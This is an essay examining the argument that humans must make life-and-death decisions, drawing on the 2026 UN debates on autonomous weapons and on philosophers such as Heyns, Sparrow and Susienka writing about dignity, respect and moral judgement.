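# Must a Human Make Life-and-Death Decisions? The Argument from Moral Gravity

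## The claim and the argument behind it

Many people believe that a human, never a machine, must decide whether a person lives or dies. Philosophers, lawyers and officials have debated this idea mostly in connection with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. On 13 November 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that a machine "must never have the power to decide" whether someone survives, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026).

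The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, takes the same position. In August 2026, the ICRC and UN Secretary-General António Guterres issued a joint appeal that called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line". Mélanie Régimbal, who heads the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office, told the press the same day that Guterres believes some decisions must forever remain with human beings, and "none more than the decision of taking or not a human life" (UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* has the recording).

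People make the same claim about doctors and judges. They say a doctor, not a scoring program, should choose which of two patients gets the last ventilator, and a judge or jury should choose between a death sentence and prison, regardless of the defendant's risk score.

A life-and-death decision is a choice that settles, or is meant to settle, whether a particular person is killed, saved or left to die. The human-decider requirement is the claim that such a decision is morally wrong unless a human makes it, however good the outcome. If a hospital's program gives the ventilator to the same patient the best doctor would have chosen, the hospital has still done something wrong under this requirement.

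Official proposals require less than this. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target humans directly. For all others, it proposes limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. A weapon that targets radars could therefore remain legal within those limits, even though a strike on a radar may kill the crew beside it. Anyone who held the human-decider requirement without exceptions would have to object to that weapon too, at least where its users expect the crew to die.

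### Where the law stands

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons yet, and states have not agreed on prohibitions specific to them. But international humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, already applies to these weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. That law requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

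On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN resolution that calls for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Five voted against it (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus) and nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. An ICRC statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) shows that the vote took place in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament.

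The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. When they met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, the ICRC wanted binding rules drafted within a year, while the United States proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines, as Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reports. Early on Saturday 21 November, the parties agreed to two more years of work, in which a group of governmental experts is to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference gave no mandate to negotiate binding rules, though Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insisted that the possibility remains open.

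The count of 163 shows wide support for regulation, but it is little evidence for the moral claim. A state can vote for negotiations because it fears that cheap weapons will reach armed groups, without holding any view on who ought to decide about a death. Opponents have mixed motives too. Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing the technology, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The argument for the human-decider requirement therefore has to be judged on its merits.

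### Rules, cases and loops

The ICRC describes the ethical problem as "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines". Distinguishing two kinds of decision that people ordinarily make together helps clarify what this delegation involves.

A rule decision fixes in advance how to handle a kind of case. A hospital committee makes one when it writes, before an epidemic, that a scarce ventilator goes to the patient most likely to survive. A case decision settles what happens to one person, such as whether a particular patient gets the ventilator tonight. In war, a commander makes a rule decision by setting a weapon to attack any vehicle of a certain type within a certain area. When the weapon strikes one of those vehicles, the strike settles what happens to the people inside.

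Delegation means arranging for a system to decide individual cases without a human making or approving each decision. A "decision" here means only that a process inside the machine settles the outcome, whether or not the machine deliberates or understands anything.

Under delegation, people still write the rule and switch the system on, but they lose knowledge of the particular case. The user of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when, or where. The human-decider requirement must therefore be about case decisions. If a human rule decision were enough, an autonomous weapon with a human programmer and a human commander would already satisfy the requirement, and critics of such weapons would have nothing to object to.

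Engineers and military lawyers sort systems by where the human stands in relation to the "loop" that runs from sensing to acting:

- **In the loop:** the system acts in a given case only after a human has decided on it. The operator of a remotely piloted drone chooses the target and fires. In a hospital, a program ranks patients for an intensive-care bed, and a doctor reads the ranking and assigns the bed.
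- **On the loop:** the system acts by itself while a human watches and can step in. Warship crews oversee missile defences in this way, without approving each shot, as Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, describes in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. Some ventilators likewise adjust a patient's oxygen automatically while a nurse keeps an eye on the monitor.
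- **Out of the loop:** the system acts and nobody supervises the case. Gisel's example is the loitering munition, a weapon that can search for an enemy radar and dive onto it. The medical counterpart is an implanted defibrillator, which detects a lethal heart rhythm and delivers a shock while the patient may be asleep at home.

Delegation covers the second and third arrangements. A supervisor who could have intervened and did not has arguably made a kind of decision, but a crew with seconds to react to an incoming missile does not weigh whether each shot is justified.

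Real systems do not always fit under one heading. *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry software that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. If a pilot has already picked the target and the software only holds the course, a human has made the case decision and a machine carries it out. If the software can switch to another target on the way, no human is in the loop for those 500 metres. An observer on the ground could not tell which kind of software a drone carries, and armies rarely publish this information.

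This partly explains why well-informed people disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist. The ICRC calls them "already a reality", and Gisel counts antipersonnel mines and missile defences among them. Alabama Public Radio reports that humans remain in control for now, though very remotely, and that humanitarian organisations fear a move to machines that decide to kill entirely on their own. Both can be right, because the ICRC is counting every weapon that triggers itself, while the broadcaster is talking about drones that choose which people to kill.

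### The argument in standard form

Why should a human have to make the case decision? The usual answer points to how grave the decision is. Régimbal's "none more than" implies a scale of gravity with the taking of life at the top, and the higher a decision stands on it, the stronger the case for keeping it in human hands. Written out, the argument has three lines:

1. Life-and-death decisions have a special moral gravity.
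2. A human must make any decision that has that gravity.
3. So a human must make life-and-death decisions.

The first line has no settled name in the literature, so we will call it the "moral gravity premise." The second is the bridging premise, because it links a fact about the decision to a demand about who makes it. The argument is valid, meaning anyone who accepts the first two lines must accept the third.

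Hardly anybody rejects the first line, at least in an everyday sense. Death is irreversible, and it takes from a person every other good they might have had. The argument therefore depends on the second line, which speakers usually leave unstated. Türk's sentence about machines is a version of the conclusion. The ICRC lists the delegation of life-and-death decisions as an "ethical dilemma", alongside humanitarian risks and legal challenges, but gives no reason in that list why delegation should be wrong in itself. Christof Heyns, the UN expert whose 2013 report on lethal robots shaped much of the later debate, came closer to stating the second line.

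The argument's conclusion depends heavily on the bridging premise, line 2. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch also starts from gravity. She told Excélsior that people tolerate the errors of technology in daily life, but that on the battlefield an error can be a matter of life or death. The natural premise to add to her point, however, is that whoever makes so grave a decision must make as few mistakes as possible. If that premise replaced line 2, the argument would support whichever decider errs least. If that turned out to be a machine, the gravity of the decision would be a reason not to leave it to a human.

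The bridging premise also applies to decisions that don't involve death. If a human must make a decision because of its gravity, then a human must make every decision of equal gravity, which might include whether to imprison someone for life or perform an operation that could leave a patient blind. Defenders can accept this, or they can reply that death is unlike everything else. If they choose the second reply, they must explain what about death makes a human necessary, and that explanation would itself be a bridging premise.

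Türk does offer material for a bridging premise. In the fuller statement that Blick's *Volker Türk* prints in German, the High Commissioner names human dignity as a concern, adds that machines cannot understand the value of human life, and points out that nobody can hold an object accountable when something goes wrong. Each reason would support a different bridging premise, so a critic who refutes one has not refuted the others. A person's dignity might entitle that person to a human decision, even from a human who understands little. Requiring the decision-maker to understand the value of human life would disqualify some humans as well as machines. Accountability might require only that some human answer for the death afterwards, whoever or whatever made the decision.

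Another worry is that line 1 already assumes line 3. If "special moral gravity" means the sort of weight that only a human may take on, anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the premise for the same reason, and the argument gives them no new grounds for believing the conclusion.

### Objections of principle and objections from performance

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, raised two different objections around the time of the Geneva conference. The first was that an algorithm should not determine life-and-death decisions, a problem Hinds told Alabama Public Radio is "not something that you can fix with better technology". The second appears in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), which spells the name Haines. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are protected from attack, and Hinds worried that the technology now being considered cannot read the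 signals that distinguish them from soldiers still fighting. The risk of misidentifying a target is therefore very high.

The second is an objection from performance. It rests on how well machines do the job, so it can weaken or vanish as they improve. Gisel gives the example of a combatant who surrenders or is wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it fires. The weapon would have to detect the change and not fire. That is hard, but we can test a machine on it and compare the results with those of a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier. Semafor's *UN Secretary-General seeks ban on AI weapons* mentions a roboticist who argues that such weapons kill more discriminately than scared human soldiers do.

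The ICRC replies to promises of this kind that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread and indiscriminate devastation instead of better outcomes for civilians. Mother Jones cites a UN report that attributes to drone strikes more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. These figures are a reason to distrust weapons makers who promise precision, but they provide little evidence about whether humans or machines make better decisions, because they include strikes by drones with human operators.

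The first objection, that an algorithm should not settle such matters, is one of principle. It would apply even to a machine that never mistook a surrendering soldier for a fighting one. We can distinguish it from Hinds's worry about misread signals by supposing that the machine makes fewer errors than the best available human. Hinds's worry then no longer applies, but the objection of principle still does, if it is sound at all.

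Türk's statement mixes objections about performance with objections of principle. It says that machines cannot assess context as humans do or make the complex judgements that international law requires. This is an objection about performance, even if Türk expects it to hold forever. The claim that machines do not understand the value of human life is harder to classify. It is about performance if it means that a machine without this understanding will choose badly, but it is a matter of principle if it means that a being without this understanding should not choose at all, even when it chooses well.

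Much of the public case for a treaty could be based on performance alone. Regulators who believe that today's weapons will kill too many of the wrong people have enough reason to restrict them without a theory of moral gravity. That reason cannot justify the human-decider requirement, which applies however good the outcome. The requirement's defenders have to explain what is wrong with a machine's decision when the machine has made no mistake.

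## A human decision is owed to the person whose life is at stake

One answer is that letting a machine make the decision wrongs the person who dies, even if the machine picks the right target. Each human being has dignity, a worth that does not depend on merit or usefulness, and on this view respecting a person's dignity includes having a human decide whether that person lives. The bridging premise is then that a human must decide because the person whose life is at stake has a claim to a human decision.

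Criminal trials show how a correct decision could still wrong someone. Legal systems around the world avoid trying people in their absence. A defendant tried that way may be guilty and get the sentence any court would have passed, but still have a complaint because nobody heard them. Christof Heyns cited this reluctance in his 2013 report to the United Nations on lethal robots, as a sign of how much personal contact matters in important decisions about people.

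### A new threshold with each death

Heyns was a South African lawyer and the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. The 2013 report says that most legal and moral codes assume that humans should decide whether to take a life or impose "other grave consequences". This assumption is very nearly the bridging premise, and it already applies to more than death. Heyns then asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obey the laws of war and save lives on average. If it is, he wrote, no level of technical competence can justify using them.

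Heyns thought it was wrong to leave the decision to kill to a machine because a human has to make that decision and "internalize" the cost of each life, accepting it as their own. Machines cannot do this, since they "lack morality and mortality". The appeal to mortality is hard to defend. In a later article, *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns linked mortality to risk, arguing that a soldier who faces danger to kill shows that there is an emergency and that life has value. But he conceded that remote-controlled weapons already weaken this link. A drone pilot thousands of kilometres away is mortal but runs no more risk than a machine does. If mortality matters, it must be because mortal beings know something about death, which is a different defence of the requirement that a human decide.

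The 2017 article separates the question of performance, "can they do it?", from the question of principle, "should they do it?". Heyns answered the second by appealing to human rights law, which forbids taking life arbitrarily. He argued that a killing is arbitrary if no human has applied their mind to whether it is necessary. Because every life has a unique value, each decision to use deadly force must be made anew, and nobody can make it in advance based on a hypothetical case.

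Heyns supported this by comparing autonomous weapons to two kinds of law. He saw the same fault in all three, that someone decides beforehand that a whole category of people may be killed. Many lawyers regard a mandatory death penalty as a violation of the right to life, because the legislature rules in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, so the judge cannot consider the individual. And in 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the defence minister to have a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because shooting it down would violate the dignity of the people on board.

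These comparisons support a claim to individual consideration, but they don't show that the consideration must be human. Humans write mandatory sentences and human judges impose them, yet the decisions are still generic. A machine that could weigh every circumstance of a case would avoid that fault. In the German case, a human minister would have given the order about a particular aircraft, and the court objected anyway. Heyns doubted that any computer could handle the full detail of a battlefield, but that objection concerns how well machines perform. He said less about the principle, suggesting that people would still see justice as "a strictly human affair" even if lawyers could not tell a computer's rulings from a judge's.

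Heyns also appeals to mercy. Today, the law must permit an attack, and a human being must also think it warranted. Autonomous weapons remove the second requirement. Heyns's example is Franz Stigler, a German pilot who in December 1943 could have earned a medal by shooting down a crippled Allied bomber but escorted it to safety instead.

Part of this is about outcomes. If human restraint saves lives that a machine would take, then humans perform better in that respect, but one would have to weigh the lives they spare against those they take out of rage or panic. The rest is about hope, because a person facing a machine has no one to appeal to. Heyns accepted that most targets in modern war have no real chance to appeal to anyone, but thought it mattered that the possibility had never been entirely ruled out. But a soldier under shellfire cannot plead with a gunner on the far side of a hill,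 so it is difficult to see what that soldier loses when a machine replaces the gunner. The loss Heyns describes is to everyone who has to live in a world with such weapons. He also thought that delegating the decision harms the dignity of the side that uses the weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, he argued at the 2016 talks in Geneva that dignity includes taking responsibility for one's own acts.

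However, Heyns asked only for human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, "not necessarily as far as every individual release of force is concerned". His test was meaningful human control, which requires enough human influence over a weapon that its actions follow human reasons and someone is answerable for them. He allowed that humans might meet this test by programming the weapon and keeping a real power to override it. He also distinguished self-driving cars from such weapons, because makers design the cars to avoid harm and the weapons to cause it.

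That is much weaker than the human-decider requirement, and it is hard to reconcile with his own premise. If every death crosses a new threshold, a supervisor who merely could have intervened may not have thought about the person being targeted. Heyns was stricter about the police, who have a duty to protect the public. In *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems* (2016), he concluded that fully autonomous weapons should have no place in law enforcement. He and another UN rapporteur also recommended that police officers who use advanced technology at demonstrations personally control any release of force.

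### Human review and the person as data

The philosopher Peter Asaro, whose work Heyns drew on, is less flexible. He argued in 2012 that the laws of war presuppose human agents. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) summarises the reasoning. Before attacking a civilian who has joined the fighting, for example, a soldier must judge whether that person's acts cause enough military harm, cause it directly, and are meant to help one side against the other. The guidance on these points requires interpretation, and a programmer can't turn it into rules as clear as those of chess.

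Asaro also held that even a process that measurably outperforms humans needs human review before it may start using lethal force. In his view, humans have no authority to kill without deliberating, so they cannot pass that authority on to a machine. If a program were better at telling soldiers from civilians, an army could use it to advise the human who decides. Pressing a button would not count as review, because the human needs time, training and information. Asaro's position therefore comes close to requiring a human decision in each case. By his standard, many attacks in which a human decides in a hurry would also be wrong.

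Many others share Asaro's view. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, most philosophical and legal writing on dignity and these weapons argues that using them without meaningful human control violates dignity and the law should therefore ban them.

Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), wanted campaigners to put this argument first. Campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs had succeeded by showing that such weapons kill civilians indiscriminately, and the campaign against autonomous weapons used the same argument. Rosert and Sauer objected that engineers may one day build weapons that tell soldiers from civilians very well, and the civilian-harm argument would then no longer apply. It also implies that machines may kill soldiers freely so long as civilians are safe. Soldiers have dignity too, they argued, and a machine that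 kills one has reduced a human being to "a data point". They drew on Germany's Basic Law, whose first article makes dignity inviolable and, on their reading, forbids treating people as objects or as mere means to an end.

If the argument works, better sensors would not answer it, which is what its supporters want. But "reduced to a data point" could mean two things. It could mean that the attacker knows the victim only through data, in which case the argument also applies to an artillery crew firing at a map reference. Or it could mean that nobody on the attacking side regards the victim as a person. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, has worked out the second idea in more detail.

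### A relation between the killer and the killed

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, begins by granting much of the case for autonomous weapons. Against ships, tanks or aircraft in a limited area, he thinks they might tell lawful targets from unlawful ones more reliably than humans do. He then looks for what might be wrong with them even so, and finds it in "War and Massacre", a 1972 essay by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. The argument runs as follows:

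1. The rules that protect civilians in war are absolute. An army may not massacre a village even if doing so would shorten the war and save lives, so these rules cannot rest on a count of casualties.
2. They rest on respect for persons. Whatever we do to another person intentionally must be "aimed at him as a subject", and he should be able to recognise himself as the one it is meant for.
3. Killing an enemy soldier can pass this test. The attacker responds to something about that person, namely that he is fighting, and accepts that he would have had a right not to be attacked if he were a civilian.
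4. Only agents can stand in such a relation, because it consists in one of them acknowledging the other.
5. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, no agent on the attacking side has decided whether that person should live or die.
6. The relation is therefore missing, and the attack fails to respect the person's humanity even if he was a lawful target.

This bridging premise is better developed than Heyns's. It explains why a machine's accuracy makes no difference, and why soldiers, who may lawfully be killed, could still have a complaint about the way they are killed. It also does not appeal to mercy or to the victim's last moments.

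Sparrow himself then attacks the fifth step, which treats the robot as the one doing the killing. Unless the robot is a moral agent, a being that can recognise moral reasons and answer for what it does, it seems more natural to call it a tool that an officer uses to kill. The relation would then hold between the officer who launches the weapon and the people it hits. The officer does not know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, so the victim's identity is not even fixed when the soldier lays it. If a relation of respect is possible with those weapons, Sparrow sees no clear reason why it would be impossible with an autonomous one.

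One could reply that landmines are disrespectful too, and Sparrow notes that many people do feel uneasy about them. He also observes that the more the makers of autonomous weapons praise a weapon for making complex decisions without human input, the harder it is to believe that it simply carries out its commander's intention. But he concedes that at least some of the weapons now under development will probably have no agency and would therefore be tools.

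The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller similarly argues that critics misuse the word "decision" when they apply it to weapons. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that even if machines don't decide as humans do, they change what human decision-makers do, and that this change deserves scrutiny. This reply is more promising for the dignity defence because it doesn't require the machine to be an agent. The complaint becomes that the officer no longer considers the people who will die, which applies equally to the officer with the cruise missile, at least if that officer hasn't thought about who is at the coordinates.

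Sparrow instead argues that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead soldier no pain, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. What counts as mutilation varies between societies, but the duty to treat the dead with respect is much less open to revision. Similarly, most people now feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person "like vermin". Sparrow takes this shared understanding to determine what the act expresses, so the officer does have a relation with the victims, but a disrespectful one.

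Defenders of autonomous weapons object that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether a robot, a piloted drone or a crewed helicopter fires it. Sparrow answers that if the robot is the officer's tool, the officer's weapon is the whole system and not just the missile, so the means of killing is different.

Sparrow admits that this leaves the theory weaker than many critics suppose, but he thinks it is still strong enough to justify a ban. Relying on convention also makes it much harder to justify requiring a human decider, because conventions can change. If people grew used to autonomous weapons, using one might stop expressing contempt. Conventions also differ between activities. Few people would say that a hospital shows contempt for a patient by fitting an automatic defibrillator. The argument may therefore show that using autonomous weapons is wrong today, but it doesn't show that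 every life-and-death decision needs a human.

### Correct decisions that nobody bears

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the American philosopher Christine Susienka argues that delegating high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade human dignity even if the AI always reaches the conclusion human experts would have reached. She focuses on doctors and judges, and sets aside weapons and self-driving cars because their decisions are often too fast for a human to take back control. A court, however, has time, and the judge has duties to the particular defendant, as a doctor has to the particular patient.

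She first disputes that handing such decisions to AI would make them neutral. People choose the training data, the cut-offs and the errors they will accept. A bank that uses a program to decide who gets a loan may care more about avoiding bad debts than about judging each applicant correctly, so it may have the program reject many people who would have repaid. But her main argument does not depend on this point, and she is willing to suppose that engineers have removed the bias and the errors.

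The main argument uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's concept of recognition respect, the respect we owe someone simply because they are a person, whatever their merits. Susienka holds that in a high-stakes decision this respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight". A human agent has to endorse the judgement in this person's case, knowing what it will mean for their life, and then carry it out and communicate it. Someone sentenced to life in prison, or refused insurance cover for a treatment that would save them, is entitled to this. An official who reads out a program's output without adopting it as their own judgement has not met that requirement.

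Philosophers often worry about a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrong and nobody can fairly be blamed. Susienka describes a different gap, which can occur even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a hospital's program correctly gives the last ventilator to one of two patients, and the other dies. There is no error to answer for. But if the doctor only passed on the result, nobody at the hospital faced the fact that this patient would die and accepted the decision as their own. The weight of a decision can also be spread across so many people in an institution that no one notices their share.

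Susienka agrees that a court run by AI would at least treat all defendants alike, but denies that this amounts to recognition, since no one would have seen any of them as a fellow human being in a vulnerable position. She adds that AI judges people by statistics about others, such as those who share their postcode, when each person deserves a judgement about their own case. She overstates this point when she writes that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A doctor who knows that nine in ten patients with a certain injury die has learned something about the patient on the table, and human doctors use such figures all the time. Her complaint is stronger against particular kinds of evidence, such as what a defendant's parents did, but it would also apply to a human judge who relied on them.

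Susienka responds to the charge that she has simply assumed AI cannot bear moral weight. She argues that present systems lack self-consciousness, emotion and vulnerability, and that even a machine that could bear moral weight would not have the obligations humans have to one another.

The second half of her argument concerns the people who hand decisions over. A judge who has to impose a sentence must consider whether the law requiring it is a good one. Juries sometimes refuse to convict under a law they think unjust, and some Americans refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act. If a program applies the law, fewer people have to consider whether the law is good. Following the philosopher John Dewey, Susienka thinks that citizens who stop making such decisions lose their sense of responsibility for their society, and with it some of the capacities that make up their own dignity. This is a reason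 for a society to keep people practised at hard decisions, but that practice is not owed to the patient or the defendant. A society could perhaps provide it by having humans make some decisions and delegating others.

Susienka doubts that it would be enough for a hospital or court to give a human the power to overrule the program. Supervisors are under pressure to go along with the output, and she cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that they may become "moral crumple zones", people whose main function is to absorb the blame. Her standard therefore requires more than a human in the loop. It does allow a doctor to consult a program, so long as the doctor then makes the judgement their own.

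### How far a right to a human decision reaches

Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, probably those that affect their liberty, health and relationships, and she leaves the exact limits to public debate. She does not treat this right as absolute. Using AI may sometimes be the best option, for instance when the alternative is a long delay, and the moral loss is then worth accepting. She would also let people choose an AI judge, as they might if they had good reason to expect prejudice from human judges.

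She names the legal scholar Aziz Huq and the philosopher John Tasioulas as advocates of such a right, but Huq gives her less support than Tasioulas does. In his 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq examines how states use machine learning in areas such as bail and welfare. He finds no general justification for the right and instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. This right would apply wherever the state uses such tools, and a person could invoke it to demand a better machine. Tasioulas, writing in 2022, holds that how we reach a decision can matter apart from its outcome. This supports a right to a human decision, but the right would not be confined to the gravest decisions, since procedures often matter when nobody's life is at stake.

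None of this establishes the human-decider requirement, which applies however good the outcome. The right Susienka defends is outweighed when the benefits of AI are large enough, and the person it protects can waive it. Her main argument also depends on roles such as doctor and judge, and a soldier has no comparable duty of care to an enemy.

If the person at risk has a claim to a human decision, they should be able to waive it, and civilians in war might well do so if the machine were less likely to kill them. Sparrow discusses a similar argument about drones, that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to much more destructive operations by the Pakistani army. He replies that a choice between two threats to one's life is not real consent. This is a fair criticism of the attacker, who perhaps should not be threatening them at all, but it doesn't show that the attacker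 respects these civilians more by choosing the option they fear more.

### Why should the victim care who decided?

The bluntest objection to the dignity defence is that the victim dies the same death from the same missile whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

Sharkey sets out the most explicit criticism of this kind, which comes from the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher. He thinks that writers on autonomous weapons use "dignity" too loosely, sometimes for the whole of morality and sometimes just to express revulsion. For him, dignity belongs to individuals and consists of a short list of basic rights, such as the rights not to be severely humiliated and not to be treated merely as a means. He accepts that autonomous weapons can violate some of these rights. Civilians who live under weapons they can neither predict nor understand may suffer dread so severe that it offends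 their dignity in the way torture does. But he does not accept that being killed by such a weapon is demeaning in itself. Piloted drones and remote-controlled missiles can also cause this dread, so it is not specific to machines making decisions.

Defenders can reply that people may suffer an indignity without feeling it, as in Sparrow's example of the mutilated corpse. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) gives another example, a peeping Tom who violates his victim's privacy even though he is never caught. But the article argues that there is something awkward about the idea. If an armed aircraft could fly either under remote control or autonomously, only the person at the switch would know which mode it was in when it killed someone, so nobody else could tell whether the victim's dignity was violated.

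The peeping Tom case shows that hidden wrongs exist, but not that being killed by an autonomous weapon is one of them. The peeping Tom took from his victim the power to decide who sees her. For the comparison to work, a defender has to say what the person under the aircraft loses when the switch is set to autonomous. *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (Lim, 2019) points out that merely asserting a loss of dignity would beg the question. The best candidate is Nagel's relation, which is missing in autonomous mode because nobody thinks about this person before they are killed. It is hard to say whether that is a loss to the victim or only a fault in the killer, and people who share all the facts may disagree about it.

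Rosert and Sauer insist that the difference matters to the person dying, whose death becomes meaningless if no one decided on it. But they think it matters even more to the society that does the killing. If no soldier has killings on their conscience, a democracy may lose touch with what war involves. That could be an excellent reason to keep humans in charge, but the society would then owe the human decision to itself rather than to the person it kills.

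Another proposal, which Pop considers in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), treats dignity as a kind of rank. Aristocrats once expected deference, and modern societies have extended that standing to everyone. Being killed by a machine, which has a lower rank, might then be an insult. According to Sharkey, Pop notes that opponents of the weapons don't argue this way. This view would give the victim a complaint that doesn't depend on fear or pain, but it would also seem to make death by landmine the same kind of insult.

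Sharkey, a computer scientist who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, accepts that they offend against dignity but does not think they are unique in this. Some philosophers hold that all war offends against dignity. Others would say the same of any weapon that causes extreme suffering, including chemical and nuclear weapons. A third group thinks autonomous weapons offend against dignity in a distinct way, because they cannot value the lives they take. Because people disagree about what dignity means, Sharkey advises campaigners not to rely on it alone. She puts more weight on what the machines cannot do, such as tell civilians from combatants.

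Autonomous weapons may still violate dignity despite her finding, since a poison that violates dignity does not become acceptable because bombs violate it too. But a general appeal to dignity can't establish that a human must decide, because humans commit most of the offences on her list while in full control. Dignity can even count in favour of the machine. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* raises the possibility that more precise weapons that kill at once might spare people the long and degrading deaths that cruder ones cause. A defender of the human-decider requirement could answer that a person is owed both a quick death and a human decision, but would then have to say which comes first when an army can provide only one.

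The defence must therefore rest on the narrower claim that someone must consider the victim before they die. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) questions whether anyone holds human soldiers to that standard, since we do not expect them to reflect on the gravity of each shot. If we excuse soldiers who fire without thinking, it is hard to fault a machine for the same omission. Otherwise, the victim has a claim to another person's attention, and a soldier who fires without giving it denies them this just as a machine would.

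## Only a being that understands death can judge when to cause it

Another defence of the requirement is that, to judge whether someone should die, the decider must understand what a death is and why it matters. Machines do not understand this, so a human must decide. This bridging premise develops Türk's remark that machines cannot understand the value of human life, and it could hold even if the victim had no claim to anybody's attention.

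Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) made a version of this argument, since attacked by several writers, in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They thought the common aversion to autonomous weapons was sound but that philosophers had defended it poorly. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), they wanted objections that better engineering could not remove and that would not also condemn driverless cars. Their two objections were that a machine cannot exercise moral judgement and that it cannot kill for the right reasons.

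### Moral judgement and rules

Because a programmer has to give a machine instructions, Purves and his co-authors inferred that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if someone could write that judgement out as a complete set of rules, and they doubted that anyone could. Suppose a weapon's rule is to attack anyone who carries a rifle towards a checkpoint. The rule goes wrong when a farmer comes to hand in a rifle. The programmer can add an exception for people who hold the rifle by the barrel, but an attacker can hold it that way too. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that any moral code will go wrong in some cases, however subtle its author. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that good moral judgement uses general principles at all.

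Philosophers who believe in moral rules also rely on judgement. John Stuart Mill thought every rule of conduct needs exceptions, and some of his successors accept that it takes sensitivity and imagination to see whether a rule applies. Purves and colleagues left open whether judgement requires consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and intuitions until they fit together, but they thought a computer could have none of these. They cited Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that explicit instructions cannot reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions*, likewise denies that autonomous weapons are full ethical agents, because their coding restricts them.

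The weak point is the assumption about programming. Philosophical Disquisitions objected that a machine can learn from sample cases and form principles that nobody gave it. This objection has become much stronger since 2015, because today's language models learn mainly from human writing and nobody gives them a complete moral code. Children also learn to judge from examples and correction, without a full set of rules. If moral judgement cannot be written as rules, that is a problem for machines that run on written rules, but not obviously for machines that learn. One may still doubt that a learning machine understands what it has learned, but that is a different objection.

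Purves and colleagues also conceded that a machine without moral judgement might make fewer mistakes overall. They distinguished empirical mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, from practical mistakes, such as deciding correctly but firing a moment too late, and moral mistakes, which are made by someone who knows all the facts but weighs them wrongly. Machines might make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes than humans. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. If judgement matters only because it prevents wrongful deaths, an army should use the machine. The objection of principle therefore needs another reason to value judgement.

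### Killing for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues argue that anyone who decides a matter of life and death must act for the right reasons. They think a machine cannot do this because it cannot act for reasons at all. On one common account, acting for a reason means acting on a belief and a desire. On another, it means taking some fact to count in favour of what one does. Both seem to require a mind. A weapon might stop firing when a soldier raises both hands, but it would not see the surrender as a reason to stop.

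The requirement has roots in just war theory, which concerns when and how it is right to fight. Under that theory, those who start a war must have a right intention, and Augustine and Aquinas also cared about the state of mind in which soldiers kill. Purves and colleagues apply the demand for right intention to everything a soldier does in battle. Dombrovszki (2021) points out in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that this goes beyond the traditional theory.

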